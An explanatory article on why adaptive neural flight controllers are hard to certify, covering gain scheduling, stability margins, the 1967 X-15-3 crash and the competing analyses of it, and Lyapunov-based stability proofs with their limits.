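# Verification and certification of adaptive neural controllers in safety-critical engineering

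## What is an adaptive controller, and why is it hard to certify?

An adaptive controller is a control system that changes its own settings while it operates, in response to measurements of how the machine it controls is behaving. Most controllers instead follow rules that engineers fixed before delivery. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces the field to the design of aircraft autopilots. By the early 1960s, practitioners were describing advanced flight control as a three-legged stool, with adaptation as one leg and aerodynamics and guidance, navigation and control as the other two.

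Adaptive controllers have since flown on research aircraft, including the X-15 rocket plane, one of which crashed in 1967, and a NASA F-15 whose neural network learned in flight in the 2000s. Boeing has used adaptive control in a guided bomb, according to *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by NASA and Honeywell for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. But as of January 2018 no regulator had certified adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace, according to the conference paper *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018). Regulators approve a system based on tests and analysis, but an adaptive controller changes in service, so it is no longer exactly the system that the engineers tested.

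### Feedback and gain

Suppose a fighter pilot pulls back on the stick to raise the nose at 5 degrees per second. The speed at which the nose rises or falls is the pitch rate. A gyroscope measures the actual pitch rate, say 3 degrees per second, and the flight computer subtracts it from the command to get an error of 2 degrees per second. The computer multiplies this error by a number, the gain, and sends the result to an actuator, a hydraulic ram that turns the movable horizontal tail. With a gain of 0.5, the tail turns by one degree. The nose rises faster, the gyroscope measures again, and this cycle, called a feedback loop, repeats many times a second. Engineers call the physical system in the loop the plant, which here is the aircraft and its actuators.

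The right gain depends on how much force the tail produces, which grows with air density and with the square of airspeed. At double the speed, one degree of tail deflection produces about four times the force. At 40,000 feet the air is about a quarter as dense as at sea level, so the force at the same airspeed drops to about a quarter. A fixed gain therefore gives too weak a correction when the aircraft is slow and high, and too strong a correction when it is fast and low.

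Violent corrections are dangerous because no loop acts instantly. A stripped-down model, which leaves out the aircraft's own damping, shows why. The error e changes according to

de/dt = −b·k·e(t − τ)

where k is the gain, b is the pitch acceleration that one degree of tail produces, and τ is the delay between a measurement and the tail's response to it. The error dies away only if the product bkτ stays below π/2, about 1.57. Let bk be 4 per second and the delay a tenth of a second. The product is 0.4 and the aircraft settles within about a second. Now double the airspeed without touching the gain. The value of b quadruples, the product rises to 1.6, and the nose swings up and down in a growing oscillation. At half the original airspeed the loop is stable but takes roughly four times as long to respond.

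At the original airspeed, the designer could have multiplied the gain by 3.9, or added another 0.29 seconds of delay, before the loop became unstable. These limits are the loop's stability margins. Engineers usually express the gain margin in decibels (6 decibels is a factor of two, so 3.9 is about 12 decibels) and convert the extra delay into an angle called the phase margin, which is 67 degrees here. They require margins because every design model leaves something out, such as actuator lag or fuselage bending.

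### From fixed gains to online adaptation

Engineers usually handle changes in speed and altitude with gain scheduling. They work out a separate set of gains for each of a finite number of airspeeds, altitudes and aircraft configurations, and store the sets in a table. In flight, the computer looks up the gains for the current condition. Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that the controller at each condition is an ordinary fixed controller, so engineers can check each set of gains at its intended condition by simulation and flight test. The method works on very complicated aircraft such as the F-35 fighter, whose control law relies on scheduled linear models (*L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems*, 2021).

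Jacklin calls gain scheduling partial adaptation. Wilkinson and colleagues do not count it as adaptation, because engineers fill in the table of gains before flight and the entries do not change in the air. They left scheduled controllers out of their certification analysis, reasoning that existing methods can already verify them.

A schedule covers only the cases that somebody listed. A table with 20 airspeeds, 15 altitudes and 4 loadings has 1,200 entries, which makes for a large but feasible test programme. If each of six control surfaces can also be either healthy or jammed at one of ten positions, the table grows to about two billion entries, and it still omits torn wing skin, a half-missing tail and engine damage. Jacklin makes the stronger claim that specifying every upset, failure and degree of damage would take "infinite sets of conditions". Even with a complete table, the controller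 would have to know which entry applies. Sensors measure airspeed and altitude, but nothing on board directly measures how much of the tail is gone.

Even without unusual damage, an aircraft can leave the range of conditions its designer planned for. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* cites the loss of a B-1A bomber in 1984, after a change of wing sweep without the matching transfer of fuel. The resulting change in stability was more than the control system could handle.

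An adaptive controller measures how the aircraft actually responds, compares that with the response the designer wanted, and adjusts its own gains to reduce the difference. In principle, it can cope with a failure that nobody foresaw. It can also perform better in ordinary flight, because a fixed design has to compromise over a range of conditions. However, Wilkinson and colleagues point out that adaptation may bring no benefit where engineers already understand the aircraft well, and that an adaptive controller can be less robust than a fixed one if it takes too long to adjust. Jacklin reports that engineers generally prefer a non-adaptive design wherever one performs acceptably.

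### Direct and indirect adaptation

An adaptive controller needs a standard of good behaviour, and in most adaptive flight controllers this is a reference model, a short set of equations for the response the designer wants. On NASA's F-15, the reference model for pitch was a second-order equation, and the engineers chose its frequency and damping to match the best grade on the military scale of flying qualities. The tracking error is the difference between the aircraft's response and the model's. An adaptation law uses that error to adjust the controller's parameters.

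An adaptive controller can adjust its gain in two main ways. In the simple pitch loop, damage might halve b, the effect of the tail. A direct adaptive controller detects only that the aircraft now lags the reference model, and it raises the gain k until the lag shrinks, without estimating b. A NASA summary of the F-15 design calls this "direct" because the system reduces the error without identifying its cause. An indirect adaptive controller first estimates b by comparing recent movements of the tail with the pitch accelerations that followed. It then sets k to 4 divided by this estimate, to restore bk to its original value of 4.

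*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the plant as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state of the aircraft, u is the control command, and f and g are unknown functions. An indirect controller estimates f and g and computes the command from them. A direct controller learns the command itself. According to the paper, the two approaches lead to very similar mathematics and rules for updating a network. Some designs, which Nguyen calls hybrid, combine both.

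The choice still affects safety. An estimate of a physical quantity has a plausible range, so engineers can set limits on it and a default value to return to, although Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the jump back to the default could itself upset the aircraft. Engineers may be unable to set such limits or provide a fallback for a direct controller, in which case the safety argument may rest entirely on analysis they complete before deployment.

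The phrase "neural network" suggests something large, and in this field it often means something tiny. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, the pilots and engineers of the F-15 project, describe their network as software that stores measurements of the aircraft's response and uses them to alter the flight control gains. According to Bosworth, the part that dealt with pitch was in essence a weighted sum:

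u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇x₇

The seven inputs were the pitch command, the pitch error, the accumulated pitch error, signals from the roll and yaw axes, a constant, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The adaptation law could add a small correction to each weight 80 times a second, whose size depended on the error at that moment. Some of the inputs were signals that the ordinary feedback loop already used, so changing their weights had the same mathematical effect as changing the loop's gains.

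The special difficulty in certifying an adaptive neural controller comes from weights that keep changing in service, not from the size of the network or the fact that it is a neural network. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a neural network that estimates how much fuel is in an aircraft's tanks. Engineers trained it on the ground and then froze its weights. Once they had reviewed its nonlinear behaviour, the remaining safety concerns were much the same as for a conventional fuel gauge.

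### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that those requirements are correct and complete. ARP4754A, the industry guideline for developing civil aircraft systems, uses the terms this way, but Jacklin uses "validation" for testing finished code against its requirements and "verification" for checking that the code does what its designers intended. Certification is a decision by an authority, such as the FAA in the United States, that the evidence is good enough for the system to fly.

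Suppose a specification requires the aircraft's pitch rate to come within 10 per cent of the reference model's in half a second. Engineers verify the controller by showing, through test or analysis, that it does so. They validate the requirement by asking whether an aircraft that behaves this way is safe to land in a crosswind or with a jammed tail. A controller can pass verification and still be dangerous if the requirement is wrong. Even a sound controller can fail to gain certification if its makers cannot produce evidence that the authority accepts. The software standards require plans, requirements and test results, but, as Jacklin observes, they provide no measure of whether a plan is adequate. The FAA and the engineers it designates must judge that. Precedent matters a good deal in such judgements, and they had no approved adaptive system to use for comparison.

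The whole process assumes that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it goes into operation (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, 2015).

### Why adaptation is hard to certify

An adaptive controller's behaviour depends on its history. Two aircraft may leave the factory with identical software, then one spends its first hour in smooth cruise and the other in hard turns through turbulence. Their controllers' weights now differ, so the same stick movement can produce different responses. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that engineers can predict an adaptive system's performance only if they know its learning history. Because the weights can take any value within a continuous range, the controller has infinitely many possible versions, even if the range is narrowed. Testers also have trouble determining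 what the correct output of a test would be.

Nguyen notes that designers can in theory make an adaptive controller fully deterministic, so that the same starting weights and inputs always give the same result. In practice, turbulence and sensor noise ensure that no two flights supply the same inputs. The controller's dependence on its history also complicates a standard protection against software faults, in which two independently designed programs compute the same command and the system compares their answers. Jacklin points out that two learning programs could reach the same end state by different routes and disagree along the way, even if neither is faulty.

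Requirements are a deeper problem, and Wilkinson and colleagues consider them the main one. A specification for a conventional controller might demand a gain margin of 6 decibels at every entry in the schedule, but it is harder to say what to require for an aircraft that has lost part of a wing. Somebody has to decide how closely the damaged aircraft must follow a reference model meant for a healthy one, how quickly the weights must settle, and whether adaptation runs all the time or only when the pilot switches it on. Jacklin thinks this last choice could affect how strictly the regulator treats adaptation. A better learning algorithm would not settle any of these questions. Specifying the correct weights and testing for them would not work either, because when a network's inputs overlap, many different sets of weights can give the same output.

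Gain margin and phase margin describe a system that does not change with time. In the worked example, the gain could rise by a factor of 3.9 before the loop became unstable. If adaptation triples the gain, the remaining factor is 1.3, so a margin calculated before the flight no longer describes the aircraft. Recomputing it at every moment is only a partial solution, because a system can be stable at each frozen instant and still diverge because of the way it changes between them. Jacklin slightly overstates the problem when he writes that these terms "have no meaning" for a controller that alters its gains in flight, and he himself allows that engineers could compute margins during steady flight or, one point at a time, in simulation. US airworthiness rules do not mention gain or phase margins. They require, for example, that oscillations die away, which a flight test can show. But a flight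 test shows only that the aircraft was stable on that day, with those weights, while a margin measures how close it was to becoming unstable. Nguyen notes that the standard stability theory for adaptive systems has no equivalent measure.

Bosworth calculated margins for an F-15 controller whose weights were still changing by fixing the weights at their average over the test manoeuvre, a choice he says was made "somewhat arbitrarily". Comparisons with weights from other moments suggested that the approximation was reasonable for those flights.

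## Did adaptation cause the loss of the X-15-3 in 1967?

The adaptive controller on the X-15-3, the third X-15 rocket plane, operated with almost no gain margin by design. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), a review for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, describes this as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The adaptive gain contributed to the loss of control that ended in a spin. Engineers disagree about whether it also caused the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft a minute later.

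### How the MH-96 set its gains

A B-52 released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and the X-15 then climbed under rocket power to the edge of space and glided home. The flight took about 12 minutes, during which the force produced by one degree of tail movement fell almost to zero and then rose again. Honeywell designed the MH-96 controller to give the pilot the same response throughout, without using a table of gains or measurements of air pressure.

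In pitch, the pilot's stick movement passed through a reference model, a lag with a time constant of half a second. The controller multiplied the difference between the model's output and the aircraft's response by the gain. It sent the result to a servo, a small actuator that drove the tail's main hydraulic actuator. With a high enough gain, the aircraft follows the model closely regardless of how effectively the tail controls pitch. The designers therefore wanted the highest gain that would keep the loop stable.

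They found it by watching for the first sign of instability. The gain changer, a motor-driven device, raised the gain until the loop of servo and actuator began a limit cycle, a small oscillation that sustains itself. The designers had placed the frequency of this oscillation above the aircraft's own natural frequency and below that of the lowest structural vibration. A bandpass filter picked it out of the servo signal, and a rectifier turned it into a voltage proportional to its size. When the voltage rose above a fixed reference, the motor turned the gain down. When the voltage fell below the reference, the motor turned the gain back up. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the comparison as

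y = |G·δ| − k_set

where δ is the controller's output, G is the filter and k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. A positive y lowers the gain and a negative y raises it.

In the simple pitch loop described earlier, the oscillation starts when bkτ reaches π/2. The MH-96 in effect searched for k = π/(2bτ) without measuring b. If a dive quadrupled b, the oscillation would grow and the motor would cut the gain to a quarter of its previous value. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by the NASA engineers Thompson and Welsh, describes the aim as "a minimum (nearly zero) gain margin". The MH-96 adjusted a single number in each axis, and it had no neural network and no proof of stability.

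The gain changer used the size of the oscillation to estimate how close the loop was to instability, but this estimate could be wrong in either direction. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contributed some signal at the filter's frequency. The gain changer could not distinguish this signal from a limit cycle, so it lowered the gain too far. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics, which then no longer passed the small oscillation, and the gain rose past its critical value. Lowering the gain too far usually did little harm because fixed-gain channels running in parallel kept it above a safe minimum, but raising it too far could make the loop unstable.

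### The record before the accident

The MH-96 first flew on the X-15 in December 1961 and was used on 65 flights, at altitudes up to 354,200 feet. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the system's biggest advantage came during re-entry. Its gain was already high in the thin upper air, so it damped out most of the oscillations before the heavy loads began. The other two X-15s had fixed gains and were often still oscillating when they reached thicker air, where a badly timed pilot correction could make the oscillations worse. NASA considered the adaptive aircraft superior for flights out of the atmosphere.

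Elsewhere the pilots gave the two systems similar ratings. They could not tell a damping ratio that varied but stayed above 0.3 from one held at 0.5. Adaptation did show a benefit on the simulator. When engineers altered the aircraft's stability until nobody could fly it unaided, it still handled acceptably with the MH-96 on. The hardware was reliable, with only two persistent failures in 65 flights.

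Engineers knew the MH-96 had weaknesses, though. Before it flew, the lower-gain system on another X-15 had made the tail vibrate at a structural frequency. The MH-96's higher gains would have made this worse, so the designers added a deep notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies. The filter delayed signals around that band, and the delay produced limit cycles of its own. They reached a compromise only by lowering the whole range of permitted gains.

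The tail surfaces could also move no faster than 26 degrees per second, and at high gain even a modest command could require faster movement. The X-15 used the same two surfaces for pitch and roll, so a pitch command that reached the rate limit could leave no capacity for roll control. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason, with the pitch gain at its maximum and far above the critical value.

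An earlier loss of control with the MH-96, in 1962, had a different cause. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) describes how Neil Armstrong tried to push the nose down while an autopilot mode that held the angle of attack opposed him. It attributes the trouble in roll and yaw largely to the airframe's aerodynamics.

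### The flight of 15 November 1967

Adams's flight plan called for a climb to 250,000 feet and a full schedule of experiments. One used a moving probe in the right wingtip pod to measure the shock wave. According to NASA (2015), the probe had flown at lower altitudes without incident, and engineers assumed it would be safe higher up. They did not know that its off-the-shelf motor contained a high-voltage component.

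*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that the B-52 released the X-15-3 at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments. All the telemetry received on the ground became erratic.

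The disturbance also reached the gain changer. Above most of the atmosphere the tail has little air to work against, so the MH-96 used small rockets, called reaction controls, to turn the aircraft. To save fuel, it armed them when the average gain rose above 90 per cent of maximum and disarmed them when the gain fell below 60 per cent, since a high gain normally meant thin air. The electrical noise drove the gain down, so the rockets stayed off for nearly all of the ballistic part of the flight. Engineers had seen a version of this fault during development, when sharp stick movements lowered the gain enough to switch off the rockets. They had added a filter and changed the switching logic, but these changes did not protect against persistent electrical noise.

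Adams had no cockpit indication that the rockets were off. Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 he rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than planned, and the nose began drifting slowly to the right. At 10:32:26 he reported that the pitch and roll dampers had disengaged, and he quickly re-engaged them. The flight controller kept telling him that he looked "real good". At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the rockets with a separate left-hand stick. He apparently responded to his attitude indicator as if it were in its usual mode, when it was in its other one, and his corrections turned the nose further away from the flight path. Thompson and Welsh note that the automatic rockets would have resisted this turn if they had been working. By 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways, and at 10:34:01 Adams radioed that he was in a spin.

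During the spin, a circuit designed to detect a failed gyroscope switched off the yaw damping because the aircraft's actual yaw rate had exceeded the circuit's limit of 20 degrees per second. Adams held the controls against the spin. His large commands and the rapid rotation masked the small oscillations that would normally have reduced the gains, so the gains all rose to maximum.

At about 120,000 feet, after three turns, the X-15 came out of the spin and into an upside-down dive at 45 degrees. Air density increases roughly seventeenfold between that height and 60,000 feet, so the gain needed to fall quickly, but it did not. At 10:34:37 a limit cycle began in pitch, with the tail surfaces sweeping through 20 degrees at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, so each cycle took about one and a half seconds. Adams now had no effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft began to break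 up at 10:34:54, near 60,000 feet, after loads of about 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

The original accident board recommended screening future X-15 pilots for susceptibility to vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation impaired Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

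### The Dydek reconstruction

In 2008 Dydek and colleagues tried to reproduce the accident in simulation and asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have prevented it. They built a nonlinear model of the aircraft and a reconstruction of the MH-96. Eighty seconds into the simulated flight, they cut the right tail surface's effectiveness by 80 per cent to represent the electrical disturbance. The heading drifted to about 15 degrees, and the aircraft left its planned path near peak altitude and began to roll rapidly as it dived. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007), the thesis behind the work, also shows undamped oscillations that kept the gain changer from setting the gain correctly.

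The team then replaced the MH-96 with its own controller, which combined a conventional design, with gains scheduled for ten points along the flight path, and an adaptive part that added corrections. The adaptive part kept its parameters within a set bound and excluded the part of the tracking error caused by the tail reaching its known travel limit. This controller had a mathematical proof of stability. It completed the flight with the same 80 per cent loss, even though the damaged surface could provide the equivalent of only 6 degrees of movement either way. Dydek and colleagues concluded that with such a controller the 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe "without a single exception".

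Their longer account, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more cautious about the cause. It examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the instability. The IEEE Control Systems Society gave it an award for outstanding magazine paper in 2011.

The simulations are good evidence that the newer controller copes better with a crippled tail surface, but Thompson and Welsh describe a different failure. In their account, noise lowered the gains and disarmed the reaction-control rockets, and the pilot then misread an instrument and turned the aircraft sideways. The model that Dydek and colleagues describe has an engine, two tail surfaces and a rudder, but no reaction controls. Their description limits the tail's travel to 30 degrees and mentions no limit on its speed, although in the final oscillation the tail moved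 back and forth at its maximum speed. The simulated aircraft also never came out of its spin, so the simulation could not reproduce the dive in which the real aircraft broke up.

Dydek and colleagues wrote that recorded data from the crash were not available, so they worked from a narrative history and radio transcripts. But decades earlier, Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight that included the pitch gain and the position of the right tail servo.

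The claim about all 200 flights is much too broad. It rests on simulations of one planned trajectory, and only 65 of the programme's 199 flights used the MH-96. The stability proof is also conditional. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky show in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* that the system's motions stay bounded when the commands vary "sufficiently slowly", but a pilot fighting a Mach 5 spin may vary them faster than that.

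### The NASA review and the limit cycle

The 2014 NASA review and Orr's 2017 analysis of the limit cycle concluded instead that the dynamics of adaptation were not a cause. Both found that the structural filters were at fault, because their designers had not allowed for the limit on how fast the actuators could move. The two findings are not independent, since Orr was the technical lead of the 2014 review, according to the notes to his lecture *NASA's First Hypersonic Research Aircraft*.

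A rough calculation shows how much delay the tail's speed limit can add. If the controller commands the tail to swing smoothly by 20 degrees either way every 1.54 seconds, the tail must move at about 82 degrees per second at its fastest. A tail limited to 26 degrees per second can manage only a sawtooth motion of 10 degrees either way, and it reaches each peak 60 degrees of phase after the command does. That lag is most of the 67-degree phase margin of the simple pitch loop described earlier. A filter can therefore pass a check that assumes an ideal actuator and still add enough delay to cause an oscillation once the tail reaches its maximum speed. Saturation also reduces the effective gain, here to about 40 per cent, which tends to stop the oscillation from growing indefinitely, so the result can be a large, steady limit cycle.

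This kind of calculation, called describing function analysis, replaces a nonlinear part with a gain and a delay that depend on the size of the motion. Orr told NASA that the review used the method to understand the X-15's oscillation, and that designers relying only on simulation "may not have found this case".

The human-factors account by Barshi and colleagues seems to contradict the review, concluding that limit-cycle oscillations "induced by the AFCS", the adaptive flight control system, produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Yet Barshi and Statler also co-wrote the 2014 review, and Orr contributed to both works. The conflict is partly about what "AFCS" covers. The system included the filters and servos as well as the gain changer, so it could have induced the oscillation even if adaptation did not.

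Accounts still disagree about how far adaptation was to blame. Barshi and colleagues list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain and the design of its adaptive gain control as contributing factors. Thompson and Welsh stress that the gain stayed high when it should have fallen, and say the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved". A fixed controller with the same filters, actuators and excessive gain might well have oscillated in the same way, which supports Orr's emphasis on the filters. But an engineer choosing a fixed gain for that part of the dive would have had no reason to set it at the maximum. The filters explain how the oscillation sustained itself better than they explain why the gain was so high when the dive began.

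Adaptation contributed to the accident well before the spin, regardless of how the dispute about the limit cycle is resolved. Electrical noise caused the gain changer to lower the gain, and the low gain switched off the rockets that would have resisted the turn.

### What the accident says about adaptive control

None of these authors attributes the loss to adaptation alone. The arcing motor began the sequence, and a high-altitude test of the motor could have prevented it. Ground control could have ended the mission early. Barshi and colleagues say that Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he took up the left-hand stick, and that doing so would probably have prevented the limit cycle. Thompson and Welsh add that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have avoided this problem. Given these other factors and the flights on which the system worked, the loss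 of the X-15-3 is not simply proof that adaptive control is unsafe.

The accident is much better evidence about how parts interact. The designers used the gain both to keep the aircraft's response constant and to decide when to arm the rockets, so a disturbance to one function disabled the other. Pitch and roll shared the same surfaces. A filter that protected the structure reduced the phase margin that the loop needed when the tail was moving at its maximum speed. Testing the gain changer by itself would not have been enough to reveal these interactions. Engineers had seen several of the problems separately and judged them tolerable. Thompson and Welsh write that the system "functioned as designed", but that its design did not account for this combination of conditions and pilot response.

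The loss did not lead NASA to abandon adaptive control. In 2013, while Orr and colleagues were reviewing the accident, NASA tested an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket on an F/A-18 fighter in more than 100 simulated launch trajectories. The controller reduces its response when it detects unwanted oscillation, an idea taken from the MH-96, and raises it when the tracking error grows too large. It makes both adjustments around a conventional fixed-gain controller whose stability margins engineers can calculate before launch.

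## What does a stability proof for an adaptive controller establish?

The standard stability proof for an adaptive controller shows that the tracking error shrinks to zero and the gains stay bounded, even when the plant's parameters are unknown. It holds only for plants that meet several assumptions, and it does not show that the controller has learned the right gains. The proof takes a few lines for a plant with a single state, and most of its limits already appear in that case.

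### From the MIT rule to Lyapunov's method

The MH-96 on the X-15 had no such proof, and neither did the best-known alternative of its day. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed what became known as the MIT rule, which *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* writes, in slightly different symbols, as

dθ/dt = −g·e·(∂e/∂θ)

Here θ is an adjustable parameter of the controller, e is the tracking error, g is the adaptation gain, and ∂e/∂θ is the rate at which the error changes with the parameter. The rule is gradient descent on the squared error. Adapting a controller towards a reference model is called model reference adaptive control, and it is still the usual approach in flight research.

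The MIT rule does not account for the time the plant takes to respond. The error at any moment reflects earlier values of the parameter, so the correction can arrive late and overshoot. For example, suppose the plant is y″ + y′ + y = θr, where r is a constant command and the correct θ is 1. Once the reference model has settled, the MIT rule keeps this loop stable only while g·r² is less than 1. With g = 0.5, the loop is stable for a pilot command of 1, but a command of 2 sets off a growing oscillation in the same aircraft with the same controller.

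Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, described the rule as heuristic and noted that even simple systems could become unstable for certain inputs. He proposed writing the stability proof first, then choosing an adaptation law that makes it succeed. Lindorff and Carroll (1972), in *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design*, credit Rang, Shackcloth and Butchart, and Parks with the first adaptive laws that guaranteed stability from any starting point.

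The proofs use a method that the Russian mathematician Alexander Lyapunov published in 1892. *Adaptive Control*, a set of lectures by the Boeing engineer Lavretsky, introduces it with a mass on a spring. Friction steadily removes energy, so one can conclude, without solving the equations of motion, that the mass must come to rest. A Lyapunov function is a positive quantity that serves the same purpose as energy in this argument, even if the system has no physical energy.

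### The proof for one state

Let x be the quantity to control, such as pitch rate, and let the plant be

dx/dt = a·x + u

where u is the control and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the aircraft is unstable without control. The reference model and the controller are

dxₘ/dt = −aₘ·xₘ + aₘ·r

u = −k·x + aₘ·r

where r is the command and aₘ is a positive number that sets how quickly the model responds. If the designer knew a, the gain k* = a + aₘ would make the plant behave exactly like the model. Since the designer does not, the controller has to adjust k in flight.

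Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives, for the tracking error e = x − xₘ,

de/dt = −aₘ·e − (k − k*)·x

The first term shrinks the error and the second is the effect of using the wrong gain. Now choose a Lyapunov function that counts both kinds of error:

V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −aₘ·e² − (k − k*)·x·e + (k − k*)·(dk/dt)/g

The unknown k* appears only in the last two terms. They cancel, whatever the value of k*, if the gain changes according to

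dk/dt = g·e·x

which leaves dV/dt = −aₘ·e². The controller can compute g·e·x from measurements. Nobody can compute V, because it contains k*, but the proof needs only the fact that V never increases.

It follows that e and k stay bounded, and so does x if the command is bounded. V cannot fall by more than its starting value, so the total area under the curve of aₘ·e² is finite. A curve with finite area could still have ever-narrower spikes that never die out, but the rate of change of e is also bounded, which rules out such spikes, so e must approach zero. This last step is known as Barbalat's lemma.

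According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, the MIT rule in hindsight amounted to using only part of a Lyapunov function, because it accounted for the tracking error but not the parameter error.

### Good tracking with the wrong gain

Let a = 1, aₘ = 2 and g = 10, so that the ideal gain is 3. The command is zero, the model starts at zero and stays there, x starts at 1, and k starts at 0. The tracking error is then x itself, and the equations reduce to

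dx/dt = (1 − k)·x and dk/dt = 10·x²

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives x² = 1 + (2k − k²)/10. At first the gain is too low to overcome the instability, so x grows. It peaks at about 1.05 when k reaches 1, after roughly 0.09 seconds, and then falls to about 0.1 by the end of the first second. The gain stops rising when x reaches zero, at k = 1 + √11, or about 4.32.

Everything the proof guarantees holds here. V falls from 0.95 to 0.09, the error vanishes and the gain stays finite. But the gain has settled 44 per cent above its ideal value, and it will stay there because the adaptation law changes it in proportion to the error, which is now zero. If engineers froze the gain at this value and the pilot then commanded x = 1, the aircraft would settle at only 0.60. With adaptation still running, the new error would restart the learning and bring the gain k down towards 3.

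A tester who saw only the first manoeuvre would have no sign of a problem. Successful tracking is evidence that the current gain suits the current manoeuvre, but the controller may not have learned anything that carries over to the next one.

### Persistent excitation

The gain stopped short of its ideal value because x died away before the data could reveal a. Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it keeps supplying enough information to identify the parameters. Formally, if φ is the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, there must be a window length T and a positive number α such that

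∫ φ·φᵀ dτ ≥ α·I

over every window from t to t + T, where I is the identity matrix. In words, within every window the signals must vary in as many independent directions as there are parameters. With one parameter, the condition requires the area under x² to exceed α in every window. In the worked example the area over all time is only 0.43, so later windows contain almost nothing.

A constant, non-zero command is enough to identify one parameter, but not two. Lavretsky controls the plant dx/dt = x + 3u with two adjustable gains, one on the state and one on the command, whose ideal values are −5/3 and 4/3. With a constant command of 4, any stable pair of gains that adds up to −1/3 holds x at exactly 4, so −1 and 2/3 hold it there as well as the ideal values do. When he simulated the same controller with a sinusoidal command, both gains converged to their ideal values.

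For linear plants, m sinusoids of different frequencies are enough to identify 2m parameters. Lavretsky says no such count is known for nonlinear plants. In another of his simulations, a nonlinear plant with six adjustable parameters received a command made of four sinusoids, which would have been enough for eight parameters in a linear plant. The plant followed the model well, but the parameter estimates were poor.

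Excitation requires the controller to keep moving the aircraft in ways that the pilot did not request. Emami and colleagues say that the condition is hard to achieve in practice, and that engineers often disturb the system deliberately at the start of operation so that the weights converge before the task begins. Such disturbances are poorly suited to an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail. In 1960, the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict as dual control, in which a controller of an uncertain plant has to probe to learn and be cautious to stay safe, and too much of either interferes with the other.

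Reusing old data can reduce this burden. *Concurrent learning for improved convergence in adaptive flight control* describes a controller that stores measurements and keeps learning from them alongside current ones. The weights then approach their ideal values if the stored data meet a linear independence condition, which the onboard computer can check. With two unknown gains, for example, two measurements that point in different directions are enough. But if the aircraft is damaged, measurements stored before the damage no longer describe it accurately.

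*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* presents the separation of tracking from learning as a strength, since a controller can behave safely before it has learned the parameters. This is an advantage in flight, where the aircraft has to stay under control from the first second. But the advantage depends on the proof's other assumptions, and noise can make the gains drift when excitation is weak.

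### Many states and a simple neural network

A real aircraft has many states, such as pitch rate, angle of attack and roll rate, but the proof stays almost the same. The error becomes a vector, and the designer replaces e² with eᵀPe, where P is a matrix computed from the reference model. The adaptation law then multiplies each signal by a weighted combination of the errors, and V falls at the rate eᵀQe, where Q is a positive definite matrix that the designer picks.

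The proof also requires that some fixed set of gains exist that would make the plant match the model exactly, even though nobody knows what they are. This is called the matching condition, and in practice it means that the unknown effects must enter the equations at the same place as the control. A change in the pitching moment satisfies it, because the tail also produces a pitching moment. If the plant's equations include an actuator between the command and the tail, the same change no longer satisfies the condition, because the command now affects the pitch equation only through the actuator. Backstepping, developed from the late 1980s, handles many such cases by designing the controller one equation at a time.

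A neural network fits into the same proof if only its output weights adapt. Emami and colleagues write the unknown part of the aircraft's dynamics as

Δ(x) = W*ᵀ·μ(x) + ε

where μ(x) is a list of fixed functions of the state, W* holds the ideal weights, and ε is the part that the network cannot reproduce even with those weights. The functions can be as nonlinear as the designer likes, because the proof only needs the weights to enter linearly. Each weight then plays the part that k played above, and its adaptation law is again a gain times an error times a signal.

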